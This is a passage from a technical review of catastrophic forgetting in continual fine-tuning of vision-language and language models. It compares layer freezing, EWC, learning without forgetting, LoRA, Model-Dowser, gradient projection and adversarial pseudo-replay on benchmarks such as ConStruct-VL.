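|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81.4 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 67.6 | 91.5 |
| Science questions | 76.7 | 77.6 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 69.9 | 59.3 |
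| Charts | 83.2 | 41.9 | 49.1 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 68.2 |
| Documents | 94.4 | 49.6 | 23.4 | 76.3 | 89.9 | 65.8 |

The bird test is multiple choice with 32 options, and the model must answer with the letter of the correct one. Random guessing would score about 3%, so the model's score of zero means it had stopped giving usable letters. Its score had risen to 91.5% by the end without any more training on birds, so it had evidently kept most of what it learned about them.

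In the other rows, too, scores vary with the answer format. Training on bird questions, which are answered with letters, did not harm performance on science questions, because they are also multiple-choice, but it roughly halved the scores on charts and documents, which need written answers. Training on counting then reduced the science score to zero and left the score on chart questions, many of which have numerical answers, at 49.1%. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high for Qwen2.5-VL as for LLaVA-OneVision, which may have made the swings larger. Backward transfer for this run was only −5.9 points, which does not reveal the fall to zero on science questions.

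A model does not always regain the accuracy it loses on earlier tasks. In the LLaVA-OneVision run, counting accuracy rose from 52.4% before any training to 70.2%, then fell to 56.6% over the next three tasks. The model lost about three quarters of its gain and did not recover it during any later task.

### Which layers produce the bias

If a shift in the answers causes forgetting, restricting the layers that most directly determine those answers should reduce forgetting. The language model in these systems is a stack of blocks, and each block adds two updates to a running vector at each position in the text.

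The first update comes from self-attention. Its query and key matrices set how much each position draws on earlier positions, its value matrix sets what information it takes from them, and its output matrix converts the result into an update. The second comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}})\big).$$

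Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The Gate and Up matrices produce a long list of activations, each high when a particular pattern is present. The Down matrix holds one vector for each activation, and the MLP adds up these vectors, each weighted by its activation. After the last block, the model compares the running vector with a vector for each word piece to calculate the probabilities of the word pieces. A Down vector that points towards the vectors for numerals therefore makes numerals more likely when its activation is high.

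Freezing the MLP's Down projection fixes the vectors the MLP can add, but training can still change when and how strongly it adds each one. This limits the shift toward numerals but does not prevent it, because the model can still learn to activate existing vectors in more situations.

Zhu and colleagues trained different parts of LLaVA-OneVision on the five skills in three different orders. The table gives average changes in percentage points. The first two columns of figures show the gain on each skill just after training and the later loss on the first four skills. The third shows the net change on all five skills at the end, and the fourth shows the change on the held-out benchmarks.

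| Part trained | Gain when learned | Later loss | Net change, five skills | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +29.9 | −25.9 | +9.2 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −12.7 | −0.5 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −0.8 | +1.7 | −1.3 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.5 | +13.0 | −23.3 |
| Attention, all four matrices | +24.9 | −2.3 | +23.1 | −0.6 |
| Attention, without its output matrix | +14.9 | −0.5 | +14.5 | +0.2 |
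| MLP, all three matrices | +31.1 | −19.5 | +15.5 | −15.7 |
| MLP, Gate and Up only | +30.5 | −4.2 | +27.1 | −2.1 |

The held-out column measures general ability, and the "later loss" column measures retention of skills learned earlier in the sequence. The two columns show largely the same pattern. Training the whole language model lowered general ability by 23.3 points and earlier target skills by 23.5. Training only attention lowered them by 0.6 and 2.3 points, but taught the new skills less well. Training only Gate and Up lowered them by 2.1 and 4.2 points, gave nearly the full gain, and produced the best final result on the five skills.

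Zhu and colleagues found by chance that attention training was stable, and explained it afterwards. From that explanation, they predicted that training Gate and Up with Down frozen would reduce forgetting, and it did. The second result is stronger evidence for the explanation because they predicted it in advance. Drift in the projector could also cause forgetting, but training the projector alone had little effect here.

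The losses behind these averages differ greatly between orders. In the default order, training the whole language model lowered scores on the four earlier skills by 7.9 points on average. The average drop over all three orders was 23.5 points, so the other two must have averaged about 31. One of those two ends with counting, so no later task can correct the bias.

The pattern mostly held for the other two models, which Zhu and colleagues trained only in the default order. On Qwen2.5-VL, training attention lowered scores on earlier skills by 1.6 points and slightly improved held-out scores, while training Gate and Up did not lower scores on earlier skills but lowered held-out scores by 4.6 points. LLaVA-NeXT forgot more whichever parts they trained. Training attention lowered its scores by 7.9 points on earlier skills and 7.7 on held-out tests, and training Gate and Up lowered them by 8.9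 and 8.7. Its net gain on the five target skills was largest when the entire MLP was trained (26.6 points, against 21.9 for attention and 20.9 for Gate and Up), so freezing Down is not the best choice for every model.

Forgetting may instead depend on how many weights are trained. Attention in LLaVA-OneVision has about 0.8 billion weights and the MLPs have 5.7 billion, so training attention may be safer partly because it changes fewer weights. But training the vision encoder, which has only 0.4 billion, did far more harm. Gate and Up make up two thirds of the MLP weights but caused only about an eighth of the held-out loss. Training only Down, which has 1.9 billion weights, would test this more directly, but Zhu and colleagues did not include that experiment.

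In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied the output embeddings of text-only language models, the vectors that a model compares with its final running vector to score each word piece. When a word piece never appears in the new data, training keeps pushing its score down, and the common optimiser Adam turns even tiny consistent pushes into full-sized steps. When the models were trained on Korean text, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings. To control for size, they also froze an equal number of weights in the main body of the model, which removed at most 12.3% of the forgetting in those five settings.

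Where forgetting arises in the model also depends on the data. Han and colleagues trained models on English instructions, which use familiar words. In models with separate input and output embeddings, freezing the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3%. Freezing the MLPs reduced it by 28% to 40%, but the models learned somewhat less. Counting and medical questions in English are closer to this case of familiar words. Zhu and colleagues also describe keeping the output embeddings frozen, so the bias they measured must have come from other layers.

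Later blocks contribute most to the bias. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much each layer's changes altered the scores of the word pieces, and found that the last four or five of the 28 blocks accounted for most of the shift. When they froze the last five blocks and trained the first 23, the model learned about as well as when they trained all the blocks, and forgot much less. When they trained only the last five, the model learned little but also forgot little, so the late blocks probably have to change together with the earlier ones to produce the bias.

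### Comparison with other remedies

Zhu and colleagues also compared selective training with four established ways to reduce forgetting, all applied to the MLPs. One was the distillation method learning without forgetting. Another, WiSE-FT, averages the original weights with the fine-tuned ones, here in a ratio of 70 to 30. A mixture of experts keeps the original MLP frozen beside a trainable copy and learns how much to use each. The fourth was LoRA. These are the final averages in the default order, in per cent:

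| Method | Five target skills | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.9 | 76.4 |
| All MLP weights, no protection | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Gate and Up only | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| Attention only | 66.6 | 76.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| Mixture of experts | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| LoRA | 60.8 | 72.2 |

The distillation result is evidence about the cause because the method penalises only changes in the output probabilities and leaves every MLP weight free to change, including Down. It recovered most of the lost general ability and kept the counting bias low. This was much the same effect as freezing Down, the matrix that most directly influences the outputs.

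Gate and Up training did slightly better than the alternatives and needed no extra model or modules. It processed 1.45 examples per second, compared with 0.81 for distillation and 0.44 for the mixture of experts. Its accuracy differed only slightly from that of distillation and WiSE-FT, and the comparison used a single task order. WiSE-FT's averaging ratio was also the best of five that Zhu and colleagues tried. LoRA clearly did worst, with less learning than the others and as much held-out loss as unprotected training.

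### Losing the format and losing the ability

Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of forgetting in *SEFE*. In superficial forgetting, the model answers an old task in the wrong form, such as a word where the task requires a letter. In essential forgetting, the form is right but the content is wrong. Superficial forgetting can hide essential forgetting. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with the coordinates of a box, we can't tell from its answer whether it could still choose the right option.

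They blame superficial forgetting on training sets in which every question has the same form. To test this, they converted a fifth of each task's examples into four other types, drawn from yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, short answers, and brief or detailed explanations, while keeping the total number of examples the same. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 with a LoRA adapter on the eight CoIN tasks.

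Under strict scoring, final accuracy rose from 41.6% to 47.9%, and the average accuracy lost since learning each task fell from 28.6 to 20.3 points. The largest improvements were on questions from blind people (20.8% to 50.5%) and science questions (54.1% to 74.5%). Converting only a tenth of the examples worked almost as well. But the varied training lowered accuracy on the last task, reading book covers, from 64.3% to 47.8%.

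This intervention shows that varied answer forms reduce forgetting, but it is weaker evidence that better formatting explains the whole improvement. CoIN's lenient scoring should be unaffected by most formatting errors, yet the average loss by that measure also fell, from 16.7 to 7.7 points. Chen, Cong and colleagues reply that some answers are so badly formed that even a lenient judge can't recover their content. The converted questions may also have taught the model more about the same images. The lenient judge also made errors, often giving high marks to an irrelevant "Yes".

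They added a second component, RegLoRA, to reduce the remaining loss. After each task, it marks the largest 2% of weight changes and penalises later training for altering the same positions. Final accuracy rose to 58.6% under strict scoring, and the average loss fell to 10.5 points. Protecting old weight changes reduced the substantial loss that remained after varying the answer forms, so formatting was only part of the problem.

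The two kinds of forgetting may also be stages of one process. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small language models on text generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text produced without some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their output, but their internal information about the rules deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. If larger models behave the same way, brief training on a new task mostly suppresses an old skill, while long training can erase it.

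On ConStruct-VL, BLIP's classifier outputs only the probability that a caption matches an image, so it can't answer in the wrong form. Half the captions in every task are false, so training doesn't generally favor "yes" or "no" either. Findings about answer formats in multimodal large language models therefore don't carry over to BLIP. Its forgetting more likely comes from changes in how the shared layers compare captions with images, and from changes in the classifier itself. Smith and colleagues got better results with a frozen classifier head, which supports the second cause.

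### Changes in image and text representations

Researchers have tested some suspected causes of forgetting by restricting gradients, freezing layers or varying answer forms, then measuring how much the model forgets. The evidence that changes in a model's internal representations cause forgetting is mostly correlational.

Nikandrou and colleagues measured how these representations changed in UNITER, ViLT and VL-Pythia, a text-generating model they built for the study. After each new task, they ran examples from the first task through the model again. They used a similarity score called centred kernel alignment to compare the resulting vectors with those from the end of the first task, treating the question's words and the image separately. In the early layers, the question and image representations changed at about the same rate. In middle or later layers, depending on the model, the image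 representations changed more. UNITER and VL-Pythia had frozen vision encoders, so their image representations changed in the layers that process images and words together.

A common form of distillation keeps the vectors for all words and image patches close to those of the previous model. A typical question had about 9 word pieces, while an image had 33 or 199 vectors, so the image dominated the average. Nikandrou and colleagues therefore gave words and images equal weight, or used adaptive weights based on how strongly each affected the loss. On the question-type sequence, the largest VL-Pythia model reached 71.9% accuracy with ordinary distillation, 72.2% with equal weights and 72.7% with adaptive weights. For UNITER and ViLT on the same sequence, equal weights improved accuracy by less than 0.1 points. All these runs also stored 1,000 examples from each task, so the method was not tested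 without old data.

In VL-Pythia, the adaptive weights placed more than 90% of the emphasis on the words, although the image representations had changed more, and this version did best. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that faster change means more harm. A representation can change a lot without affecting the answers, and a small change in the words may matter more. The experiment shows that the balance between words and images can slightly affect forgetting, but it doesn't show that their different rates of change cause forgetting.

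*Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* reports a similar link for attention between words and images. In two models, severe forgetting was most likely when the pattern of attention had changed greatly and its fine detail had weakened. But some tasks were moderately forgotten even though attention changed little, which the paper attributes to shifts in the answers or a bias towards language. Other tasks kept most of their accuracy despite a large change in attention, though the model may still have changed which evidence it uses.

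## Can earlier skills be protected by limiting how far the model changes?

Even without the old data, a trainer can measure how much the model has changed since it learned an old task. The oldest remedies for forgetting add a penalty for this change to the new task's loss. Some measure the change in the model's weights, and others measure it in the model's outputs. More recent methods freeze chosen weights, or let them change only in directions that should preserve old behaviour.

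### Penalties on changes to the weights

The simplest penalty, L2, adds up the squared changes in all the weights:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2.$$

Here θᵢ^old is the value of weight i before the current task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value in proportion to how far it has moved. It treats all weights alike, so with λ = 1, moving any weight 0.2 from its old value adds ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 to the penalty.

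An old task usually depends much more on some weights than on others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore multiplies each squared change by an importance Fᵢ:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old data}}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

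The importance is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix. To calculate it, the trainer runs old examples through the model at the end of the old task. For each example, the trainer finds how fast the log-probability of the answer y changes as the weight changes, squares that rate, and averages over the examples. With λ = 1, moving a weight of importance 10 by 0.2 adds a penalty of ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2. If the importance is 0.1, the same move adds a penalty of 0.002. To be worthwhile, the first move must therefore lower the new loss by a hundred times as much as the second.

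The EWC penalty squares the weight changes because of the shape of the old loss. Once a model has learned a task well, the gradient of that task's loss is close to zero, so the inner product of the old and new gradients predicts almost no damage from a small step. The damage then depends on curvature, or how steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. Fisher information approximates this curvature when the model fits the data well, so the EWC penalty with λ = 1 estimates how much the old loss has risen.

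EWC's estimate holds only near the old weights, and it treats each weight separately. Suppose an output depends only on the sum of two weights, each with importance F. Raising both by 0.2 changes the sum by 0.4 and raises the old loss by ½ × F × 0.4² = 0.08F, but the EWC penalty is only 0.04F. Raising one by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 leaves the old loss unchanged, but the penalty is still 0.04F.

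### A penalty on changes to the outputs

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the distillation method that Li and Hoiem introduced in 2016, lets the weights move freely and penalises departures from the old model's answers. For a caption task, let q be the teacher's probability that a caption matches its image, and p the current model's. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\big[-q(x)\log p(x) - (1-q(x))\log(1-p(x))\big].$$

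The second term is lowest when p equals q. The inputs x come from the current task, which causes two problems.

One is that the teacher hasn't learned the current task. Suppose it assigns a 0.9 probability that the false spatial caption "a dog under a couch" matches a picture of a dog on a couch. The correct answer is 0, but distillation pushes the model toward 0.9. With λ = 1, the combined loss for this example is lowest at p = 0.45, so the model barely learns to reject the caption. Smith and colleagues attribute a drop from 73.7% to 70.8%, when they added LwF to layered adapters on six tasks, to this kind of reduced ability to learn.

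The other problem is that the new inputs may not test the old skill. The colours in spatial captions are almost always right, so the captions give the student few examples like "a pink dog" from which to learn the teacher's rejection of wrong colours. A student could match the teacher on nearly every spatial caption and still fail to detect wrong colours.

### Results on ConStruct-VL

Smith and colleagues ran all three methods on full BLIP. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with average forgetting by their stage-to-stage measure in brackets.

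| Method | Seven combined tasks | Seven Visual Genome tasks | Four cleaner tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP before training | 77.8 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 73.9 (6.9) | 78.0 (6.9) | 80.2 (7.4) |
| L2 | 76.4 (4.6) | 77.4 (5.2) | 83.7 (3.0) |
| EWC | 73.3 (6.1) | 72.8 (7.2) | 86.0 (1.1) |
| LwF | 79.4 (4.3) | 77.0 (5.8) | 81.2 (6.3) |

On the seven combined tasks, only LwF ended above untrained BLIP, by just 1.6 points. On the Visual Genome tasks, all three methods ended below sequential fine-tuning with no protection. Freezing the classifier head after the first task, a much cruder restriction, reached 81.3% on those tasks. On the four tasks from Visual Attributes in the Wild, all three methods helped, and EWC came within 1.5 points of the method Smith and colleagues designed for the benchmark.

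EWC was thus the best of the three on the short stream and the worst on both long ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the cleaner data explains why their own method had a smaller lead on the short stream, but they don't explain EWC's reversal. The streams differ in length, caption source, and the order and kinds of concepts (the short one has no relations between objects). No run changes only one of these, so any explanation is conjecture, though some fit the results better than others.

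A penalty can be too rigid for the model to learn or too weak to prevent forgetting. On the long streams, training with EWC led to about as much forgetting as unprotected training, which suggests that the penalty was too weak. Tuning may be one reason, because Smith and colleagues chose each method's settings on a stream of three attribute tasks and kept them for everything else. That stream is similar in length and content to the four-task stream, but not to the seven-task streams.

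Distance may also matter, because each importance score describes the loss near the weights where a task ended, and six more tasks can move the model far from there. Su and Zhang's failed predictions for full training runs in language models show how unreliable local estimates can become. Noisy captions could make the scores worse, since a wrongly labelled example produces a large gradient and may give high importance to weights that matter little. The way accuracy is measured may also exaggerate the failure. The long streams begin with the large spatial task, and final accuracy pools all test items, so losing the oldest skill lowers it considerably.

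L2's advantage over EWC on the long streams is easier to explain, though this is also a guess. Smith and colleagues note that L2 can sometimes do better when a model is pretrained. L2 penalizes changes to every weight. EWC measures importance only on the tasks in the sequence, so it leaves other weights nearly free to change, including some that pretraining made useful.

Running EWC on four Visual Genome tasks, and retuning it on a long stream, would help distinguish between some of these explanations. Gao and colleagues took their L2 and EWC results from Smith and colleagues, but reran LwF with a LoRA adapter. Adding distillation lowered BLIP's final accuracy from 75.4% to 70.9% on the seven combined tasks, but raised it from 71.5% to 80.1% on five cleaner tasks. LwF therefore shows the same split between long and short streams as EWC. But with two other versions of BLIP, distillation helped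 on every stream, though sometimes by less than a point. LwF remained at least 10 points below joint training in all these runs.

### Is it enough to train fewer weights?

A LoRA adapter limits change without any penalty, because most of the model stays frozen. In Gao and colleagues' runs, LoRA trained 6.2 million weights and full fine-tuning trained 224 million. On the seven combined tasks, LoRA ended at 75.4% and full fine-tuning at 65.2%, and forgetting from the best earlier score was 20.7 points instead of 30.3. But the advantage depended on the starting model and the tasks. Each cell below gives final accuracy with full fine-tuning and then with LoRA:

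| Starting model | Seven combined tasks | Seven Visual Genome tasks | Five cleaner tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 65.2 → 75.4 | 63.9 → 69.2 | 67.1 → 71.5 |
| BLIP, better-filtered captions | 67.2 → 72.0 | 70.1 → 70.0 | 72.0 → 79.7 |
| BLIP, extra NLVR2 training | 67.2 → 69.6 | 73.4 → 68.7 | 73.2 → 75.6 |

LoRA was better in seven of the nine comparisons, about equal in one and clearly worse in one. It still scored about 13 to 26 points below joint training. The comparison may overstate LoRA's advantage, because Gao and colleagues may have trained the full model at a learning rate suited to adapters.

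A high learning rate can cause a great deal of forgetting by itself. Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, fine-tuned the last 20 language layers of LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renderings of objects. The model's average score on six general benchmarks fell from 61% before training to 5% with a learning rate of 0.0001, 29% with 0.00002, and 52% with 0.000005. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was about 90% in all three cases. All three runs trained the same weights, so the number of trainable weights can't explain the difference. Part of LoRA's apparent protection of BLIP may therefore reflect damage that large update steps did to the fully fine-tuned model.

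Low forgetting with LoRA can also mean that the model learned little. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained the text-only model BERT on four language tasks: entailment, paraphrase, grammatical acceptability and sentiment. Over five runs, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. Yet final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%).

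Adding the forgotten points back to the final accuracy shows why, since the fully trained model must have averaged about 79% just after learning each task, and the LoRA model about 60%. Every task has two possible answers, so 60% is not far above guessing. Pandey used the same learning rate, 0.00002, for both methods, and it was probably too low for LoRA. The other study probably had the opposite problem, a rate too high for full fine-tuning. EWC forgot 15.5% in Pandey's best setting but reached 67.0%, the highest final accuracy of the three, though with a different set of random seeds.

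Pandey also froze different parts of BERT. Training only the last two layers gave 14.8% forgetting, and training only the classifier gave 3.1%, close to LoRA's 2.6% in the same comparison. Keeping nearly all of the model fixed therefore probably matters more than LoRA's low-rank form. But when Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, the paraphrase task lost about 36 points with LoRA, even though average forgetting was 5.6%.

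An adapter limits what kinds of changes training can make, but not how large they are. LoRA also failed to protect general ability in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Training fewer weights can reduce forgetting, but the remaining changes can still harm earlier skills.

### Freezing the weights that most affect the output

Hwang and colleagues try to find the harmful changes in advance. Their method, Model-Dowser, gives every weight a score and freezes the high-scoring ones. If weight Wᵢⱼ carries a signal hⱼ from input j to unit i, changing it by ΔW shifts the unit's value by ΔW × hⱼ. The effect on the model's output also depends on how sensitive the output is to that unit, written ‖Jᵢ‖. Training hasn't started, so nobody knows ΔW yet, and the method uses the weight's current size in its place:

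$$S_{ij} = \|J_i\|\cdot|W_{ij}|\cdot|h_j|.$$

A weight of 0.5 with an input of 3 and a sensitivity of 2 scores 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3. A much larger weight scores almost nothing if its input is usually near zero. Unlike EWC's importance, this score can be computed without correct answers, because it measures how much the output would change, not whether the answer would get worse.

It requires no old data either. Hwang and colleagues generate 64 prompts by feeding the model random word pieces and letting it continue them, then average the scores over those prompts. Calculating the sensitivities exactly would take one backward pass for each output, so they instead combine the outputs with random plus and minus signs and square the resulting gradient. On average the cross terms cancel, which leaves the squared sensitivity. The resulting ranking of weights had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking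 from 64 real text queries.

The method then freezes the top-scoring 90% of weights in each layer and trains the rest. In one test, Hwang and colleagues trained the last 20 language layers of NVILA-Lite-2B on 10,000 captioned photographs from COCO. They combined the caption score and the average of the six general benchmarks into a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. By this measure, Model-Dowser scored 85.7 and full fine-tuning scored 39.7. The benchmark average stayed at about 63% with Model-Dowser but fell to about 25% with full fine-tuning.

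Most of that protection comes from freezing many weights rather than from choosing which ones to freeze. On ImageNet-R, with all 28 language layers trainable, full fine-tuning scored 24.0 on the combined measure. Training a random 10% of the weights scored 68.0, and training the 10% with the lowest importance scores reached 69.7. The choice mattered more when half of the weights could change, with random selection scoring 55.0 and selection by importance scoring 62.7.

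Lowering the learning rate is also a strong alternative. In the LLaVA-1.5 runs on ImageNet-R, Model-Dowser kept 57% on the general benchmarks, while full fine-tuning at the same learning rate kept 29%. At a quarter of that rate, full fine-tuning kept 52% and learned the new task slightly better, which closes about four fifths of the gap without any scoring. Model-Dowser also improved at the lower rate, reaching 60%.

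These tests involve only one new task after pretraining. To protect a colour skill during later spatial training, the trainer would have to score the weights again after the colour task. Self-generated text might not exercise colour judgement, and the scores would then have the same coverage gap as LwF.

### Keeping attention patterns steady

*Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* reports a link between attention changes and forgetting, and bases a training penalty on it. The method treats the attention from a question's words to each part of the image as a small greyscale picture. A Fourier transform then breaks this picture into waves of different widths and directions. Attention spread over a whole scene consists mostly of wide waves, while attention on a small sign also includes narrow ones. The method records only the strength of the waves, not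 their position, so the record stays the same if the sign appears elsewhere in the image.

For each skill s, such as counting or reading, the trainer stores the mean μₛ and variance Σₛ of these statistics. Later training adds a penalty for departures from them:

$$\sum_s \pi_s(q)\,(\phi-\mu_s)^{\top}\Sigma_s^{-1}(\phi-\mu_s).$$

Here φ holds the current attention statistics, and πₛ(q) is the estimated probability that question q requires skill s. The formula is much like EWC's, but it penalizes changes in attention statistics instead of weights, and it lets statistics that already varied a lot change more. Another penalty keeps image-text similarities close to those in the original model.

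The main test divided the VQA v2 dataset into ten tasks by question type and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them in order. The method ended at 52.0% with 2.4 points of forgetting, compared with 44.1% and 18.3 points for sequential fine-tuning, 45.0% and 15.7 for EWC, and 45.8% and 14.2 for LwF. Joint training reached 55.0%. The method is a large improvement over the older penalties, but the attention statistics may not account for most of the gain. Either of its two penalties is nearly enough alone, since the method still reached 50.1% without the attention penalty and 51.6% without the similarity penalty.

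The experiments also compared other ways of describing attention. Matching the raw attention maps gave 50.8%, so discarding position helped a little. Using one shared set of statistics for all skills gave 51.1%. This is encouraging for captions that mix skills, since the method loses little when the skill a question requires is unknown.

### Confining updates to unused directions

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GNSP*, fix the output of each trained layer on inputs from old tasks. Their method, gradient null-space projection, develops the idea behind *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* and applies it to CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. Put the old inputs to a layer in the rows of a matrix X, so that the layer's output is XW. If an update ΔW satisfies

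$$X\,\Delta W = 0, \qquad\text{then}\qquad X(W+\Delta W) = XW,$$

and the layer responds to the old inputs exactly as before. The null space of X contains the directions that the old inputs don't use. If every old input is a multiple of (1, 0), for example, the output on old inputs depends only on the first row of W. Training can change the second row freely, and the model can use it to learn a new input such as (1, 1).

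Peng and colleagues store XᵀX rather than X, which contains a representation of every old example. The size of XᵀX depends only on the width of the layer, and they add up these matrices over the tasks. XᵀX keeps the information they need because it has the same null space as X: if XᵀXv = 0, then ‖Xv‖² = vᵀXᵀXv = 0. They then find the directions in which the old inputs have the smallest components and project each new gradient onto them.

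In practice, CLIP's old inputs use almost every direction at least slightly, so allowing changes only in unused directions would leave the model almost unable to learn. Peng and colleagues therefore also allow changes in the weakest directions, which together can make up at most 15% of the total strength. Old outputs can then shift slightly, so they are no longer guaranteed to stay exactly the same.

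They tested the method on eleven image classification datasets in sequence, including aircraft, flowers, food and handwritten digits. Final accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 77.3% for unprotected training of the same layers. The full method also uses distillation on 1,000 ImageNet images to keep CLIP's image-text comparisons close to their original state. Projection alone reached 86.5% and distillation alone 80.7%, so projection did most to protect the learned tasks. But with projection alone, average accuracy on datasets not yet learned was 61.4%, down from 65.4% for the original CLIP, because the stored matrices protect only the kinds of input used to build them.

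When Peng and colleagues used the current task's images as the reference data, final accuracy was 83.4%, lower than with projection alone. This is consistent with the argument against distilling on new-task inputs, though the teacher was the original CLIP, which had learned none of the eleven tasks.

The benchmark is easier than ConStruct-VL because it is task-incremental and its datasets look very different from one another. ConStruct-VL's colour and spatial captions describe similar photographs in similar words, so their inputs to a layer probably share many directions. Projection might then either leave a model like BLIP too little room to learn the second skill or protect the first only loosely.

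## Can saved copies of earlier models replace their lost training data?

Distillation on new captions protects an old skill only if those captions test it, and spatial captions rarely contain a wrong colour. Along with ConStruct-VL, Smith and colleagues proposed a method that uses saved models to create such examples. It keeps a copy of the model after every task. During training on spatial relations, the copy saved after the colour task guides small changes to a true caption until that copy gives a lower probability that the caption matches the image. The current model is then trained to lower its own probability for the altered caption by the same amount.

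The method has two parts. Layered-LoRA stores the past models cheaply, and adversarial pseudo-replay uses them to alter the captions.

### Storing past models as layers

In Layered-LoRA, each task adds a new LoRA adapter on top of the old ones. After task i, a weight matrix is

$$W^{i} = W^{i-1} + A^{i}B^{i} = W^{0} + \sum_{s=1}^{i} A^{s}B^{s},$$

where W⁰ is the pretrained matrix. During task i, the trainer freezes W⁰ and all earlier adapters and learns only Aⁱ and Bⁱ, which have rank 16. The adapters go into the linear layers of the image encoder, the text encoder and the cross-attention part. The design also covers embedding layers, which look up a vector for each word piece. Bias terms and normalisation layers stay frozen.

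Stopping the sum at s = 2 in every layer recovers the model as it stood after task 2. Each task adds 6.2 million weights, or 2.8% of BLIP's 224 million, so the model and its seven sets of adapters hold 267 million weights. Eight full copies (the pretrained model and one for each task) would hold 1.8 billion. Storing adapters instead of full copies saves memory but not computation, because each past model still needs its own pass through the network. At the end of the sequence, the trainer merges all the adapters into W⁰.

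Freezing the old adapters does little to preserve their effect, because a new adapter adds its output to the same sum and can cancel theirs. Gao and colleagues compared Layered-LoRA, without any replay, with a single adapter trained on all the tasks one after another. Layering raised BLIP's final accuracy by only about one point on the seven combined tasks and on the Visual Genome tasks, but by 12 points on five cleaner tasks.

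### Altering a caption until a past model rejects it

Adversarial pseudo-replay starts from a true image-caption pair in the current task, such as a picture captioned "a dog on a couch". Let $P_j(T,I)$ be the probability, according to past model j, that text T matches image I. The goal is to find a nearby text for which this probability is much lower.

Words are discrete, so nobody can change "dog" by a small amount. The trainer instead changes the vectors that the text embedding layer produces for the words, and freezes that layer in all the models so that they share the same vectors. The altered text T′ starts as a copy of T, and each step updates it by

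$$T' \leftarrow T' - 0.01\cdot \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial P_j(T',I)}{\partial T'}\right).$$

The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative, so each step moves every number in the text's vectors up or down by 0.01. Among changes of at most 0.01 per number, this one lowers the probability the most, to a first approximation. The trainer takes ten steps, so no number moves by more than 0.1 in total.

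The altered vectors need not match any real words. Smith and colleagues expect the colour model to push the vectors towards a colour that contradicts the image, as if the caption now mentioned a pink dog. In their examples, the changes reflect the concept that the past model had learned, though the procedure only requires the probability to fall.

The trainer then measures how much each model's probability fell, for past model j and for the current model i:

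$$\delta_k = P_k(T,I) - P_k(T',I), \qquad k\in\{j,i\}.$$

The replay loss is the absolute difference between the two falls, averaged over the true pairs in a batch. The full training loss adds it up over all past models:

$$L^{i} = L_{\text{new}} + 0.2\sum_{j=0}^{i-1}\operatorname{avg}\,\big|\delta_j-\delta_i\big|.$$

Each past model produces its own altered text. The sum starts at index 0, so it includes the pretrained BLIP as a past model. This gives the method something to preserve even during the first task.

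Suppose the colour model's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the caption changes, while the current model's falls only from 0.85 to 0.75. The replay loss is the difference between the two falls, 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and with the weight of 0.2 it adds 0.12 to the training loss. The ordinary loss on the true caption is −ln 0.85, or about 0.16. The replay loss would be zero if the current model's probability fell to 0.15 instead of 0.75.

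Training the current model to match the fall in the past model's score, rather than the score itself, avoids ordinary distillation's pull towards an old model's wrong answers. A low past score for the true caption then doesn't limit the current model's score for it. If the past model's score falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the current model's can fall from 0.95 to 0.45 without penalty, because both fall by 0.5.

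In the same example, the current model barely rejects the altered caption, giving it a probability of 0.45, yet the loss would penalise any lower probability. The loss is therefore least useful when the past model already gives the true caption a low probability, because that probability has little room to fall.

### Results on the three task streams

Smith and colleagues tested three versions of the method. One uses all past models, another uses only the latest, and the third skips the gradient steps and gives each image a random caption from elsewhere in the batch. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with average forgetting by their stage-to-stage measure in brackets.

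| Method | Seven combined tasks | Seven Visual Genome tasks | Four cleaner tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | 79.4 (LwF) | 81.3 (frozen classifier head) | 86.0 (EWC) |
| Random captions | 78.6 (1.5) | 77.2 (3.7) | 85.4 (1.4) |
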